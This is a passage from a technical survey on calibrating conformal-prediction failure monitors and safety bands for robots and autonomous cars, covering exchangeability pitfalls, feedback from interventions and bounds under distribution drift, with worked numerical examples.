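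This criterion differs from the area that Diquigiovanni and colleagues use to compare bands. The half-width at each step is q/w(t), and since the weights sum to 1, the reciprocals of the half-widths sum to 1/q. Minimising q therefore minimises the harmonic mean of the half-widths, an average in which small values count most. The criterion favours a band that is tight at the early steps, where forecasts are accurate, even if it is wide later. That suits a car that replans often better than one that must commit to a long manoeuvre.

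Cleaveland and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated pedestrians and on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, averaging over 100 random splits of the data. The target coverage was 95%:

| Forecast | Steps | Calibration runs | Coverage, α divided by steps | Coverage, weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian positions | 20 | 646 | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| F-16 altitude | 25 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 95.3% |

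The weighted maximum gave smaller bands in both cases, and the relative improvement was larger for pedestrians. Dividing α by 20 means calibrating each step at its 99.75% quantile, which is far above the 95% quantile when errors have a long tail, as the pedestrian errors did.

Choosing the weights takes few runs. For the pedestrians, 50 of the 646 calibration runs were enough. For the aircraft, using 400 runs instead of 100 made the band slightly narrower but left fewer runs for computing q, and the standard deviation of the coverage between splits rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

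### Requirements written in temporal logic

Some requirements involve timing as well as distance. A car may be allowed to drift from the centre of its lane if it returns soon enough and then stays there. Engineers write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. Each STL formula has a *robustness* value, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if it violates it. For the rule "stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds", the robustness is the lowest altitude in those two seconds minus 750.

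Checking such a rule while the system is operating is called runtime verification. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to do this with forecasts. The direct method subtracts the robustness of each actual calibration run from the robustness of its forecast. The difference measures how much the forecast overestimated robustness, and it is a single number however long the run or complicated the rule. The monitor certifies a new run if its predicted robustness exceeds the calibrated threshold q. A certified run can violate the rule only if the forecast overestimated its robustness by more than q, which happens with probability at most α.

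The indirect method first puts a band around the predicted states, dividing α by the number of time steps, and then computes the lowest robustness of any path inside the band. It is more cautious than the direct method and needs more data, but it shows which part of the rule is at risk and when. For the two-second altitude rule, with 200 time steps and α = 0.05, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, while the direct method needs at least 19.

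The team tested both methods on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid the ground, using 5,680 calibration runs. In 96 of 100 test runs, the direct method's forecast was too optimistic by at most q. Neither method certified a run that then violated the rule.

In CARLA, they applied the direct method to two neural-network controllers that steered a car through a long left turn. One rule limited the car's distance from the lane centre. The other required the car to return close to the centre within five seconds of any large deviation and stay there for five seconds. With 200 calibration runs per controller, the forecast was too optimistic by at most q in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, depending on the controller and the rule. A result of 92 is compatible with a 95% guarantee because the limited calibration and test sets together produce a standard deviation of almost 3 percentage points. At most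 two of 100 runs were certified but violated the rule.

The theorem's wording invites a stronger reading than its proof supports. It states that if the predicted robustness exceeds q, the run satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − α. This sounds like a statement about certified runs, but Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional. The proof bounds the share of all runs that are certified *and* violate the rule. If a monitor certifies only 10% of runs and α is 0.05, up to half of the certified runs could be violations. An operator who wants to know how far to trust a certificate has to divide α by the share of runs that receive one. (*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses deployment runs that differ from the calibration runs.)

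### When the band changes the motion it predicts

The planning theorem of Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues assumes that the car's actions do not change how the pedestrians move, which they consider approximately true if the car drives cautiously. But the width of the band affects how cautiously the car drives. A wide band keeps the car far away, and the pedestrians walk as if it weren't there. If their predictable behaviour then leads to a narrower band, the car passes closer, and some of them stop or step aside. The calibration data were collected when the car kept farther away, so they no longer match how the pedestrians move. Recalibrating with new data changes the band, which changes the car's plan and the pedestrians' behaviour again.

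Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, use a simulator to break this circle before the robot moves:

1. Plan a path as if the forecasts were exact.
2. Simulate how the crowd would react to a robot following that path.
3. Compute the half-widths from the prediction errors in the simulation.
4. Plan again with these half-widths, adding a penalty for departing from the previous plan.
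5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plan and the half-widths settle, or until a fixed number of rounds is complete.

The test used 100 simulated scenes with 10 people, forecasting 1.25 seconds ahead in five steps. A person's path stayed inside the band for the whole forecast 93% of the time on average, against 85% for a band calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. The robot's presence clearly affected the prediction errors. However, α was 0.05 for each step, so the guarantee for one person over all five steps was only 75%, and both methods exceeded it. The better coverage didn't measurably reduce collisions. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 scenes, against 99 with the band calibrated in advance.

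The theorem for the whole crowd gives a safety probability of at least 1 − αNT for N people and T steps. With these settings, αNT = 0.05 × 10 × 5 = 2.5, so the lower bound is −1.5 and guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee for the whole crowd would require α = 0.05/50 = 0.001 at each step. Taking the maximum over people and steps, as in R, would avoid this division.

The guarantee also requires that the loop converge, so that the final plan produces the same human behaviour as the plan before it, and that simulated people behave like real ones. The experiment couldn't test the second requirement because the same crowd model moved the people in both the robot's simulator and the test scenes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round worked about as well as ten, and they expect real crowds to require more rounds.

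Another problem is that the calibration pools the errors of all the people over overlapping stretches of each simulated episode and treats every error as a separate exchangeable case. Errors from the same episode are closely related, so the errors from two episodes, which the team found sufficient in practice, contain much less information than the same number of independent errors would. The rank argument applies to whole episodes, and two are too few to give a finite threshold at α = 0.05.

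Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, recalibrate on repeated runs of the current plan and allow a margin for each change of plan. The band has the same radius r at all steps. The vehicle starts with a radius large enough to be safe and carries out the resulting plan many times. These runs give a calibrated radius q, usually smaller than r. Switching to q at once would be a mistake, because q describes how people respond to the *old* plan. The new radius r′ must also cover any change in their movements caused by the new plan:

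r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|.

Here κ limits how much the prediction errors can grow for each unit of change in the radius. It is the product of two sensitivities, of the plan to the radius and of other people's movements to the plan. If q is smaller than r, the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

For example, with r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.33 metres. It exceeds q by 0.33 metres, which is half the 0.67-metre reduction from r. The radius can shrink again in each further round as long as the newly calibrated q is below it.

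The guarantee applies to each round's plan separately. With probability at least 1 − δ over that round's calibration runs, the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. This is the same kind of confidence bound described earlier for a single monitor, and it requires extra data. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calibration can leave out about 6% of the observed errors instead of 10% with 1,000 runs per round, and only about 1.4% with 200 runs.

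The team first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, while the predictor assumed that the pedestrian would keep walking at a constant velocity. A fixed radius of about 0.54, calibrated without the car's influence, covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths once the car was present. Recalibrating every round without the extra margin also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, though coverage recovered once the radius settled. With the margin, coverage stayed on the 90% target throughout, and the radius settled at about 0.78. Low coverage does not necessarily mean collisions, since the simulated pedestrian leaves the band by moving away from the car.

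In the second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the measured coverage of the bands stayed above 90%. No flights were unsafe under any method, including the fixed radius and recalibration without a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour in response to the new plans. The test therefore shows that the method can reduce an overly cautious radius, but not that the margin was needed for safety.

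The theory also covers less of this test than the results suggest. The team calibrated a radius for each of the five drones and used the largest, so that the band would hold for all of them at once. But this guarantees 90% coverage only for each drone separately, so the chance that the band fails for at least one drone could be as high as 50%. Calibrating the largest error among the five would have given the joint guarantee. The test also used a κ of 0.6, which meets the safety guarantee's requirement for this update rule (κ below 1) but not that of the proof that the radius converges (κ below 1/3).

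On a real street, κ may be hard to keep below 1. The method assumes that a small change in the car's movements causes at most a proportionally small change in everyone else's. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross can violate this assumption, because a slightly slower car may lead them to cross instead of wait, which shifts their path by several metres. The designer must also know a safe starting radius and repeat a comparable encounter hundreds of times under each plan, which is much easier in a simulator than at a crossing.

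## What exchangeability requires, and how practice breaks it

Pedestrians who react to a car can break exchangeability. So can a designer's choices about how to count the runs, where to get them or what else to do with them, even if the robot, its task and its surroundings stay the same.

### What counts as one case

Ten runs of 200 steps contain 2,000 scores but count as only ten cases, because the rank argument compares whole runs. The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

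Suppose a designer ignores this and treats the 2,000 scores as separate cases. For α = 0.05, the threshold is then the 1,901st smallest score. If the score stays constant within each run and differs only between runs, there are ten different values, and the 1,901st score belongs to the highest-scoring run. A new successful run exceeds it with probability 1/11, or 9.1%. If the scores at different steps are independent instead, each step of a new run has about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and more than 99.9% of 200-step runs set off an alarm. When the score is constant within runs, a smaller α doesn't help. Even at α = 0.001, which 2,000 cases would seem to allow, the threshold is still the highest run's score and the false alarm rate is still 9.1%.

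Sometimes even a whole run is too small to treat as an exchangeable unit. Suppose a team records ten runs on each of five days, the light changes from day to day, and the robot then goes to work on a sixth day. Old runs from the same day resemble each other, and the new run shares its day with none of them, so the 51 runs are not exchangeable. If the light alone determined the score, the 50 old runs would have only five different scores, and the new run would exceed the largest with probability 1/6. Taking one run from each day restores exchangeability but leaves only five cases. Recording five runs on each of ten days would therefore be more useful.

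### Several cases from one driving scene

Recorded driving data has the same structure, with scenes in place of days. Luo and colleagues picked one trajectory at random from each scene because trajectories within a scene are correlated. They considered different scenes distinct enough to be exchangeable. If a test case is also a random trajectory from a new random scene, it is exchangeable with the calibration cases and the bound on misses holds.

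A car on the road checks many trajectories in every scene. Luo and colleagues argue that each trajectory, taken on its own, is still exchangeable with the calibration set, even though the test trajectories depend on each other. This is true of a trajectory picked at random from a random scene, but it may not be true of a particular one, such as the first in each scene, when the car may only just be pulling out.

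The bound can also fail when all trajectories are counted together. Suppose half the scenes are quiet, with 5 trajectories each, and half are busy, with 50 each. Busy scenes supply half of the calibration cases but 91% of the trajectories the car checks. If the monitor misses a larger share of dangers in busy scenes, its overall miss rate can exceed ε. To prevent this, the designer would have to give busy scenes more weight in the calibration set.

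Misses can cluster even when the bound holds for each case. Suppose an operator's fleet meets 1,000 unsafe situations and the monitor's true miss rate is 5%. The expected number of misses is 50, whether or not the situations are related. If the situations are independent, the standard deviation is about 7. If they come from 100 scenes with ten situations each, and the monitor either catches or misses all ten in a scene, the standard deviation is about 22. This clustering matters to the operator, but not to a driver who meets only one unsafe situation.

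Luo and colleagues see evidence against strong correlation in their reshuffled Lyft data, where the miss rate had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 percentage points for ε between 0.02 and 0.10.

However, this check would give much the same result for any data. Shuffling makes every ordering of the calibration and test cases equally likely, and if there are no ties, this alone determines how much the number of misses varies. With 50 unsafe calibration cases and 50 unsafe test cases, the standard deviation would be roughly 3 to 6 percentage points over the same values of ε. The shuffled data also seem to have contained only one trajectory per scene, so no two test cases could have come from the same scene. It would be more informative to apply one threshold to *all* the trajectories in each test scene and check whether misses cluster within scenes more than chance would explain.

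### Runs that do two jobs

A functional band's multiplier q and its modulation function s(t) must be computed from separate runs. If the same runs supply both, the deviations are no longer exchangeable, as Diquigiovanni and colleagues point out, because the calibration runs influence the scale used to measure the deviations and the new run does not.

*Foresight* appears to make this mistake. Its appendix describes computing the mean, the spread and the quantile from the same n successful calibration runs.

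If a run had only one time step, this would do no harm. The threshold is μ + q · s, where q is the k-th smallest value of (score − μ)/s. Multiplying q by s and adding μ gives back the k-th smallest score, whatever μ and s are. This no longer works with many steps, because q comes from one run's largest deviation, at one step, but sets the threshold at every step.

To see the size of the error, suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed with variance σ² at each step, and s(t) is a fixed constant. A calibration run is part of the mean and pulls it slightly towards itself, so its deviation from the mean has variance σ²(1 − 1/n). A new run's deviation has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). New deviations are therefore wider by a factor of

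√((n + 1)/(n − 1)),

which is about 5% for 20 runs and 11% for ten. The calibration runs look more ordinary than they are, and the threshold comes out too low.

A 5% difference has a large effect on the false alarm rate because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution. With 20 runs of 100 independent steps, and q set to the largest calibration deviation, the false alarm rate should be 1/21, or 4.8%. Reusing the same runs to compute the mean raises it to about 8%.

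Reusing the calibration runs to estimate the spread as well as the mean is much worse. An unusual run increases the standard deviation by which its own deviation is divided, so no calibration run can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, or 4.2 for n = 20. A new run has no such limit. In the same example, the false alarm rate rises to roughly 40%. Real scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, which reduces the error because a run then behaves as if it had fewer steps.

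*Foresight* has small calibration sets, which makes the error larger. It assigns a twelfth of all runs to calibration. For ManiSkill-Long, a group of four simulated tasks such as stacking six cubes, this is about 27 runs, of which about ten would be successes. The best version of the detector used α = 0.02 on these tasks, which requires at least 49 successes even without reuse.

The detector also depends on a world model, a network that predicts how the scene should change after the robot's next movements. The team trained the part that makes these predictions on every run outside the test set, including the calibration runs. Its predictions are probably better for the calibration runs than for new ones, so the danger scores may also differ, in either direction, and the rank argument no longer applies. Leaving the calibration runs out of the training would fix this.

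*SAFE* avoids one of these problems by building its bands with the method of Xu and colleagues, which uses separate runs for the multiplier. But *SAFE* chose the detector's settings, such as its learning rate, to best separate successes from failures in the same held-out runs it used for calibration. Successes in these runs may therefore score lower than new successes would, which would again make the threshold too low.

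The effect of such tuning depends on how many settings the designer tries and how differently they behave. In an extreme case, a designer has 19 successful runs and ten candidate scores whose peaks are independent and follow the same distribution. If the designer sets each score's threshold at its highest peak across the runs, then keeps the score with the lowest threshold, the false alarm rate is about 14% instead of 5%. The candidates in a real search are much more alike, and *SAFE* did not choose them by their thresholds, so tuning probably raised its false alarm rate far less.

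If there are too few successful runs to split, the designer can get μ(t) and s(t) from another source, such as a simulator, and use all the successful runs to set the multiplier.

### Human demonstrations and other people's robots

Human demonstrations can also supply the reference curve, but the designer has to compute the multiplier from the robot's own runs. Xu and colleagues trained their scores on demonstrations, then calibrated the bands on successful runs of the finished policy.

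Calibrating on the demonstrations used to train the score network would have made the threshold too low, because the network fits its training data more closely than new runs. Luo and colleagues avoided the same problem by keeping the driving scenes used to train their path predictor out of the calibration set.

Holding back some demonstrations from training removes this error but leaves a second one, because people and policies move differently. A policy may hesitate between plans or need two attempts at a grasp that a human demonstrator gets right the first time. The guarantee would then cover new human demonstrations rather than the policy's runs, which are the ones that need monitoring.

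Successful runs of the same policy are not always exchangeable. When Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions on their real robot, successful runs were often slow or jerky and had higher scores than ordinary successes. Bands calibrated on ordinary successes sometimes flagged nearly all the successes under changed conditions.

Xu and colleagues suggest that such clumsy successes should perhaps count as failures. A designer may define them that way, and the guarantee then covers only clean successes. But if the designer removed clumsy runs from the calibration set and still counted them as successes in use, the threshold would be lower and the guarantee would no longer hold.

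Runs from a different policy are also a poor substitute for a policy's own runs, even on the same robot and task. *Foresight* tested this for the detector itself, using two policies, ACT and π₀.₅, on the same robot arm. A detector trained on π₀.₅ runs separated ACT's failures from its successes with an area under the ROC curve of 94%. A detector trained on ACT runs reached only 56% on π₀.₅, little better than guessing. *Foresight* suggests that this is because π₀.₅ recovers from more mistakes. If π₀.₅ misses a toy lion, it may pick up the banana first and then return for the lion, whereas ACT may fail. A detector that has seen only ACT's runs may mistake the recovery for a failure. For the same reason, a threshold set from ACT's successes may not hold for π₀.₅, and a designer who retrains a policy should collect new calibration runs.

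### Runs of different length and pace

Successful runs rarely take equally long, so their score curves differ in length. The rank argument allows any method that turns each run into one number by the same fixed rule. The simplest rule takes the maximum in R over the steps the run lasted. The reference curve and modulation function must then be defined for every step a new run might reach. If no run in the first part of the data lasted beyond step 150, the designer can extend both functions by repeating their last values, and the bound holds as long as the same extension applies to the calibration runs.

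Many programs need arrays of equal length, so they pad short runs by repeating the final score. This is safe if the live monitor stops when the run ends. The extra steps can increase a calibration run's maximum deviation but can't reduce it, so padding can only raise q and make false alarms rarer.

Cutting all calibration runs to the length of the shortest is unsafe if the live monitor runs past that length. For example, if successful runs last between 100 and 150 steps and calibration uses only the first 100, the calibration does not limit false alarms after step 100. If the monitor tracks a running total that rises throughout the run, a constant threshold calibrated at step 100 could flag most of the longer successes.

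The same mismatch can arise from how a laboratory ends its runs. *SAFE*'s real-robot runs have a fixed length for each task, and a threshold calibrated on them remains valid for a robot that stops as soon as it succeeds. LIBERO runs stop at success, so a threshold calibrated on them does not account for any later steps. If the deployed robot keeps holding its gripper over the finished task, each idle step is another chance for a false alarm.

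Differences in pace don't break the guarantee if they vary in the same way among old and new runs, but they do widen the band, as with the boys' growth spurts. Diquigiovanni and colleagues simulated waves that were each shifted in time at random by up to half a period in either direction, so a peak in one curve could coincide with a trough in another. The conformal bands still kept their 90% coverage.

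To narrow the band, a designer can restart the clock at an event that the robot can observe, such as the gripper closing on an object. The guarantee still holds because this rule uses only past observations and applies to every run alike. Stretching or compressing every run to the same length, so that the grasp always comes halfway through, is a worse method because it requires the run's final length, which is unknown while the robot is still working. If the live monitor uses clock time instead, it compares unstretched scores with a threshold for stretched ones, and the guarantee fails.

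### Alarms that stop the run

When *SAFE* raises an alarm in use, the robot stops or a person takes over, so nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. The guarantee concerns this unseen outcome, because a false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have succeeded if left alone. Luo and colleagues likewise define an unsafe situation by what would happen without a warning.

This does not affect a monitor's first calibration if the designer collected the runs with no monitor active, or with one that only recorded its alarms. It does make the guarantee hard to check afterwards. If an operator records every stopped run as a failure, the measured false alarm rate is zero by definition. If a driver brakes in response to a warning and no accident follows, the warning looks false, so an alert that prevented every accident would appear to have raised only false alarms.

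Recalibrating on the logs causes a more serious problem. The monitor stops runs that cross the threshold, so the log's successful runs all stayed below it, and a new threshold calibrated on them will be lower. With α = 0.05 and plenty of data, the first threshold flags 5% of runs that would have succeeded. The second also flags 5% of the rest, for a total of 9.75%. After ten calibrations, the monitor stops 40% of runs that would have succeeded, although each calibration seems to meet its 5% target.

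If the designer bounds misses instead, the logs contain only the failures the monitor missed, which looked the least dangerous. Suppose the first threshold catches 95% of failures, and the designer recalibrates to catch 95% of the remaining 5%. The miss rate falls to 0.25%, well within the bound, but the lower threshold could make false alarms very frequent.

One solution is to select some runs at random *before they start* and let the monitor record its alarms on them without intervening. These runs have the same distribution as the others would have without intervention, so the designer can use them for calibration. If one run in ten is selected and the robot succeeds 90% of the time, collecting 19 successes takes about 210 runs. This is reasonable for a robot that folds towels. Letting failures happen would be indefensible for a car or a robot near people, so the designer has to use a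 simulator or a human supervisor who steps in only at the last moment. Simulated runs may not be exchangeable with real ones, and if a supervisor stops a run, someone still has to judge whether it would have failed.

### One average for rain and sun

Even when exchangeability holds, a marginal guarantee averages over conditions as well as over calibration sets. Suppose 90% of a car's unsafe situations occur in sun and 10% in rain, both in the calibration data and on the road. A monitor that misses 2% of dangers in sun and 32% in rain has an average miss rate of exactly 5%. It meets a 5% target overall but is inadequate for a driver who sets out in the rain.

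One goal Luo and colleagues set for future work is a warning system whose guarantee holds both in rain and in dry weather. If the car can detect rain, the designer can calibrate a separate threshold for it, just as their method treats unsafe cases separately from safe ones. But a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 unsafe cases in rain, and if only one unsafe case in ten occurs in rain, the designer needs about 190 unsafe cases in total. Dividing the data further, by day and night or by city and motorway, soon leaves groups too small for any finite threshold.

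Robot tasks vary even more than weather. In one dataset that *Foresight* uses, a policy attempted each of ten household tasks 50 times and succeeded in 306 of the 500 runs. It put cream cheese and butter in a basket all 50 times but put two moka pots on a stove only once. Even if every successful moka-pot run set off an alarm, the average false alarm rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. Setting a separate threshold for this task at α = 0.05 would require 19 successes, or about 950 attempts at this success rate.

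Collecting the same number of successes for each task gives rare successes more influence, but the calibrated false alarm rate is still an average across tasks. *SAFE* recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks on its real robot. If a band calibrated on equal numbers of successes from all 13 tasks had an average false alarm rate of 5%, the rate could be 65% on one task and zero on the other twelve. The monitor would then be nearly unusable for a customer who wanted the robot for that one task.

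The average miss rate also depends on how common each condition is. If the car's owner moves to a wetter region, where 40% of unsafe situations occur in rain, it rises from 5% to 14%, even though the monitor performs as well as before in each kind of weather.

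## How the guarantees weaken when conditions drift

*Drift* is any change that makes deployment runs follow a different distribution from the calibration runs, such as a change in how often it rains. Drift weakens the guarantees by an amount that depends on how far apart the two distributions are, although that distance is usually hard to measure.

### What can change, and which error rises

Scenes and sensors change most often, such as when someone bumps a camera or the robot gets a green towel instead of a white one. Scores that measure unfamiliarity then tend to rise in both successful and failed runs, so false alarms increase while misses may become rarer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, some scores that need no training, such as one for jerky movement, separated failures from successes better under changed conditions than under normal ones.

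A robot that follows written instructions can also receive a new task. The detector may then raise false alarms on successful runs because they look unfamiliar, and miss failures because they don't resemble the ones it learned from.

Updating the policy changes the runs even if the surroundings stay the same. If a retrained policy moves more smoothly and its successive plans agree more closely, a score based on disagreement between plans falls, and false alarms become rarer. But if the plans also agree more closely during failures, the monitor misses more of those failures.

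The relationship between score and danger can also change. On an icy road, a path predictor that assumes normal braking gives low-risk scores to situations that are now unsafe, so more of them go unflagged. A robot that handles slippery packaging can have a similar problem. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes policies that sometimes issue lifting commands as if the robot had grasped an object when it hadn't. A score computed only from the commands could look normal throughout such a failure.

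### The total variation bound

The *total variation distance* d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if you can always tell from a run which distribution it came from.

Let P be the distribution of successful runs during calibration and Q their distribution in deployment. Once the threshold is set, "the run sets off an alarm" is an event, which we call A. By the definition of d,

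Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d.

The rank argument limits the average of P(A) over calibration sets to α, and d is the same for every calibration set. If the new run is independent of the calibration runs, this gives

P(false alarm in deployment) ≤ α + d.

By the same reasoning, the miss rate is at most ε + d, where d is now the distance between the old and new distributions of *unsafe* cases. A confidence bound for a single monitor also weakens by d.

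Conditions can drift only slightly overall but greatly among the unsafe cases. Suppose 1% of driving situations are unsafe, and after a change in traffic rules they are all of a new type, while the safe situations stay the same. The distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.01 for all situations, but 1 for the unsafe ones. The miss rate could then be as high as 100%.

The bound cannot be improved much without knowing more about the drift. If a tenth of successful runs now contain a new object that always triggers an alarm, and the rest are unchanged, then d = 0.1. At α = 0.05, the false alarm rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, just under the bound of 15%.

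### How much a shift in the scores costs

Suppose the run-level deviation R of successful runs follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.645. Drift then raises the mean of R and leaves its spread unchanged:

| Rise in the mean of R | False alarm rate | Distance d | Bound α + d |
|---|---|---|---|
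| 0 | 5.0% | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 1 | 26% | 0.38 | 43% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.68 | 73% |

A rise of half a standard deviation, which would be hard to see in a plot of a few dozen runs, more than doubles the false alarm rate. The bound is well above the actual rate because it allows for the event whose probability differs most between the two bell curves. That event is exceeding the midpoint between their means, and the alarm threshold is farther out, where the curves differ less in how often they exceed it.

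The same drift multiplies the false alarm rate by more when the target is stricter. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 2.326, and a rise of 1 in the mean of R increases the false alarm rate to 9.2%, about nine times the target, compared with about five times for α = 0.05. Drift can also raise the false alarm rate without changing the mean. If the standard deviation of R grows from 1 to 1.5, a 5% false alarm rate becomes 13.6%.

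The miss rate can be calculated the same way. Suppose R for unsafe runs also has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set so that 5% of those runs stay below it and are missed. If drift lowers their mean R by 1, the miss rate rises to 26%.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

A run can contain hundreds of camera images, each with many thousands of pixel values, so no two runs are exactly alike. If we estimated the distance between two distributions by counting how often each run occurs in a sample from each, we would always get 1, even if the distributions were the same.

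A classifier trained to tell old runs from new ones provides only a lower limit on the distance d, while the guarantee needs an upper limit. If the classifier labels 80% of new runs and 10% of old runs as new, d is at least about 0.7, because "the classifier labels this run as new" is one of the events over which d takes the maximum. If the classifier finds no difference, d could still be large, because the classifier may just be a poor one.

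The distance between whole runs can also reflect changes that don't affect the score. For example, repainting the laboratory wall makes any new image distinguishable from the old ones, so d = 1 and the bound on the false alarm rate exceeds 100%. But if the score doesn't depend on the wall's color, the actual rate hasn't changed.

The alarm depends only on R, a single number, so the derivation also works with the distance between the old and new distributions of R. This distance is never larger than the distance between the distributions of whole runs. The derivation needs only a bound on how much the probability that R exceeds any given threshold can rise.

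Even this takes many runs to estimate. With 50 successful runs from the new conditions, a standard confidence bound (the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality) locates these probabilities only to within about 19 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 740 runs. By contrast, 19 successful runs from the new conditions are enough to set a new threshold at α = 0.05. The drift bound is therefore more useful for reasoning about drift than for computing an error rate.

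### Drift that happens during calibration

The argument so far assumes that all the calibration runs come from one distribution. If conditions drift gradually, they no longer do. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2022) covers this case, allowing for data that change over time or depend on one another.

Put the n calibration deviations and the new one in a list, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of this list and that of the same list with the i-th and the new deviation swapped. Then

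P(false alarm) ≤ α + (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

To see why, call a deviation "high" if it ranks above k in the whole list, where k is the rank used for the threshold. A false alarm occurs exactly when the new deviation is high. Swapping the new deviation with the i-th exchanges their roles, so the probability that the new one is high exceeds the probability that the i-th is high by at most dᵢ. At most a fraction α of the deviations in any list can be high, so the average of these probabilities over all n + 1 positions is at most α. Averaging the inequalities gives the bound. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) likewise describes coverage as depending on the distances between the data and copies with two entries swapped.

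If the runs are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing and every dᵢ is zero. If they are independent and all the calibration runs share one distribution, each dᵢ can be nearly twice d, so the simpler bound α + d is better.

The general form is useful for slow drift. Suppose a team records one successful run a day, and swapping the new run with one from i days ago gives dᵢ = 0.01 × i. With 20 days of calibration runs and α = 0.05, the bound is 15%. With 40 days, it is 25%, because the extra runs are older and less like the new one. This is why one of the remedies in the next section gives recent runs more weight.

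### Visible and invisible errors

An operator usually notices a rise in false alarms but may not notice a rise in misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate. It raises 45 false alarms and 95 genuine ones, or 140 in total. If drift increases R in successful runs by 1, as in the table, the total rises to about 329. Someone will investigate, although they may first have to check whether the robot is failing more often.

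If drift instead lowers R in failed runs by 1, the monitor catches 74 failures instead of 95, and the total number of alarms falls to 119, which looks like a slight improvement. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail, the total falls from about 59 to 57, a change too small to distinguish from chance. People may discover an unfolded towel later, but a near-collision that triggered no alarm may leave no record.

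### A raised camera and a crumpled towel

Xu and colleagues tested their functional bands under two different kinds of change. For one, they raised the external camera in simulation by 10 cm partway through each run, as if someone had bumped it. The flow-matching policy's success rate fell from 85% to 63% on Transport, from 98% to 84% on Can, and from 77% to 53% on Toolhang. In tests of 2,000 runs per task, they found that bands calibrated before the change, with α = 0.05, still detected failures well.

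That conclusion doesn't hold for the STAC score. Under normal conditions, the functional band was more accurate than a constant threshold on three of the four tasks. After the camera moved, the band was less accurate on Transport (weighted accuracy of 0.46 against 0.72) and Can (0.05 against 0.26), and more accurate by only 0.01 on Square and 0.03 on Toolhang. Weighted accuracy combines false alarms and misses, so we can't tell from these figures which were responsible.

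On the real robots, the team changed the starting conditions. In the towel-folding task, they crumpled the towel, which was rare in the training data, and put an unfamiliar blue spatula next to it. In a second task, picking up a fallen cup and wiping up the spill, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. Most scores did worse with bands calibrated under normal conditions. Some bands flagged nearly every successful run, a false alarm rate close to 100% instead of the intended 5%. By the bound, such an increase is possible only if the old and new distributions of R are at least about 0.95 apart.

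The samples were small. Each setting had 50 test runs, of which 26 to 38 succeeded, so one more false alarm changes the measured rate by 3 or 4 percentage points. But chance can't explain a rate near 100%. The smallest of these calibration sets used 12 runs to set the width of the band. For the threshold to flag half or more of the successes comparable to the calibration runs, all 12 runs would need deviations below the median for such successes. The probability of that is 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000.

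Xu and colleagues attribute the alarms to the poor quality of these successes, and to the real policies being more sensitive to change than the simulated ones. If so, the monitor detected a real decline in performance, which the robot's operator might want to know about. But the alarms no longer helped to tell which runs would fail. In the crumpled-towel test, 42% of runs failed, so if an alarm sounds in nearly every run, only about 42% of alarms occur in runs that fail.

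### Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless

Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on ten simulated tasks with seven kinds of change, affecting the background, camera, instruction, light, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting position. Of the 1,400 changed runs, 751 succeeded. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the layout changed to 77.5% when the camera changed, so a change in conditions did not by itself reliably predict failure.

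The system uses a classifier to decide from the first image and the instruction whether anything has changed. If so, a second model estimates the risk of failure as the run proceeds. On tasks it hadn't trained on, the classifier flagged 84.6% of the changed inputs and 6.2% of the normal ones. The distance d between normal and changed runs is therefore at least about 0.78, which makes the guarantee α + d nearly worthless for such changes.

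If the classifier's verdict were itself the alarm, it would often sound for successful runs after a change. In the published counts, the classifier flagged 580 of the 751 successful changed runs (77%) and 93% of the failures, compared with 6% of normal inputs. This is an extreme case, because Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier to detect changes, but any score that mainly measures unfamiliarity has the same weakness.

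The second model does better because it also uses the robot's movements and internal features. Its threshold is a fixed risk of 0.5 instead of a conformal threshold, so there is no α to compare its error rates with. After 60 actions, it rated 12.5% of the eventual successes as likely failures, but 50.7% of successes had crossed the threshold at least once between actions 10 and 60. Stopping the robot at the first alarm would therefore have interrupted about half of the successful runs, while raising the share of failures caught from 70.7% to 83.5%.

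The 45 failures that the classifier labeled normal are a less visible problem. When the two models are used together, those runs receive no risk score, so the second model can't raise an alarm.

### Tasks absent from the calibration set

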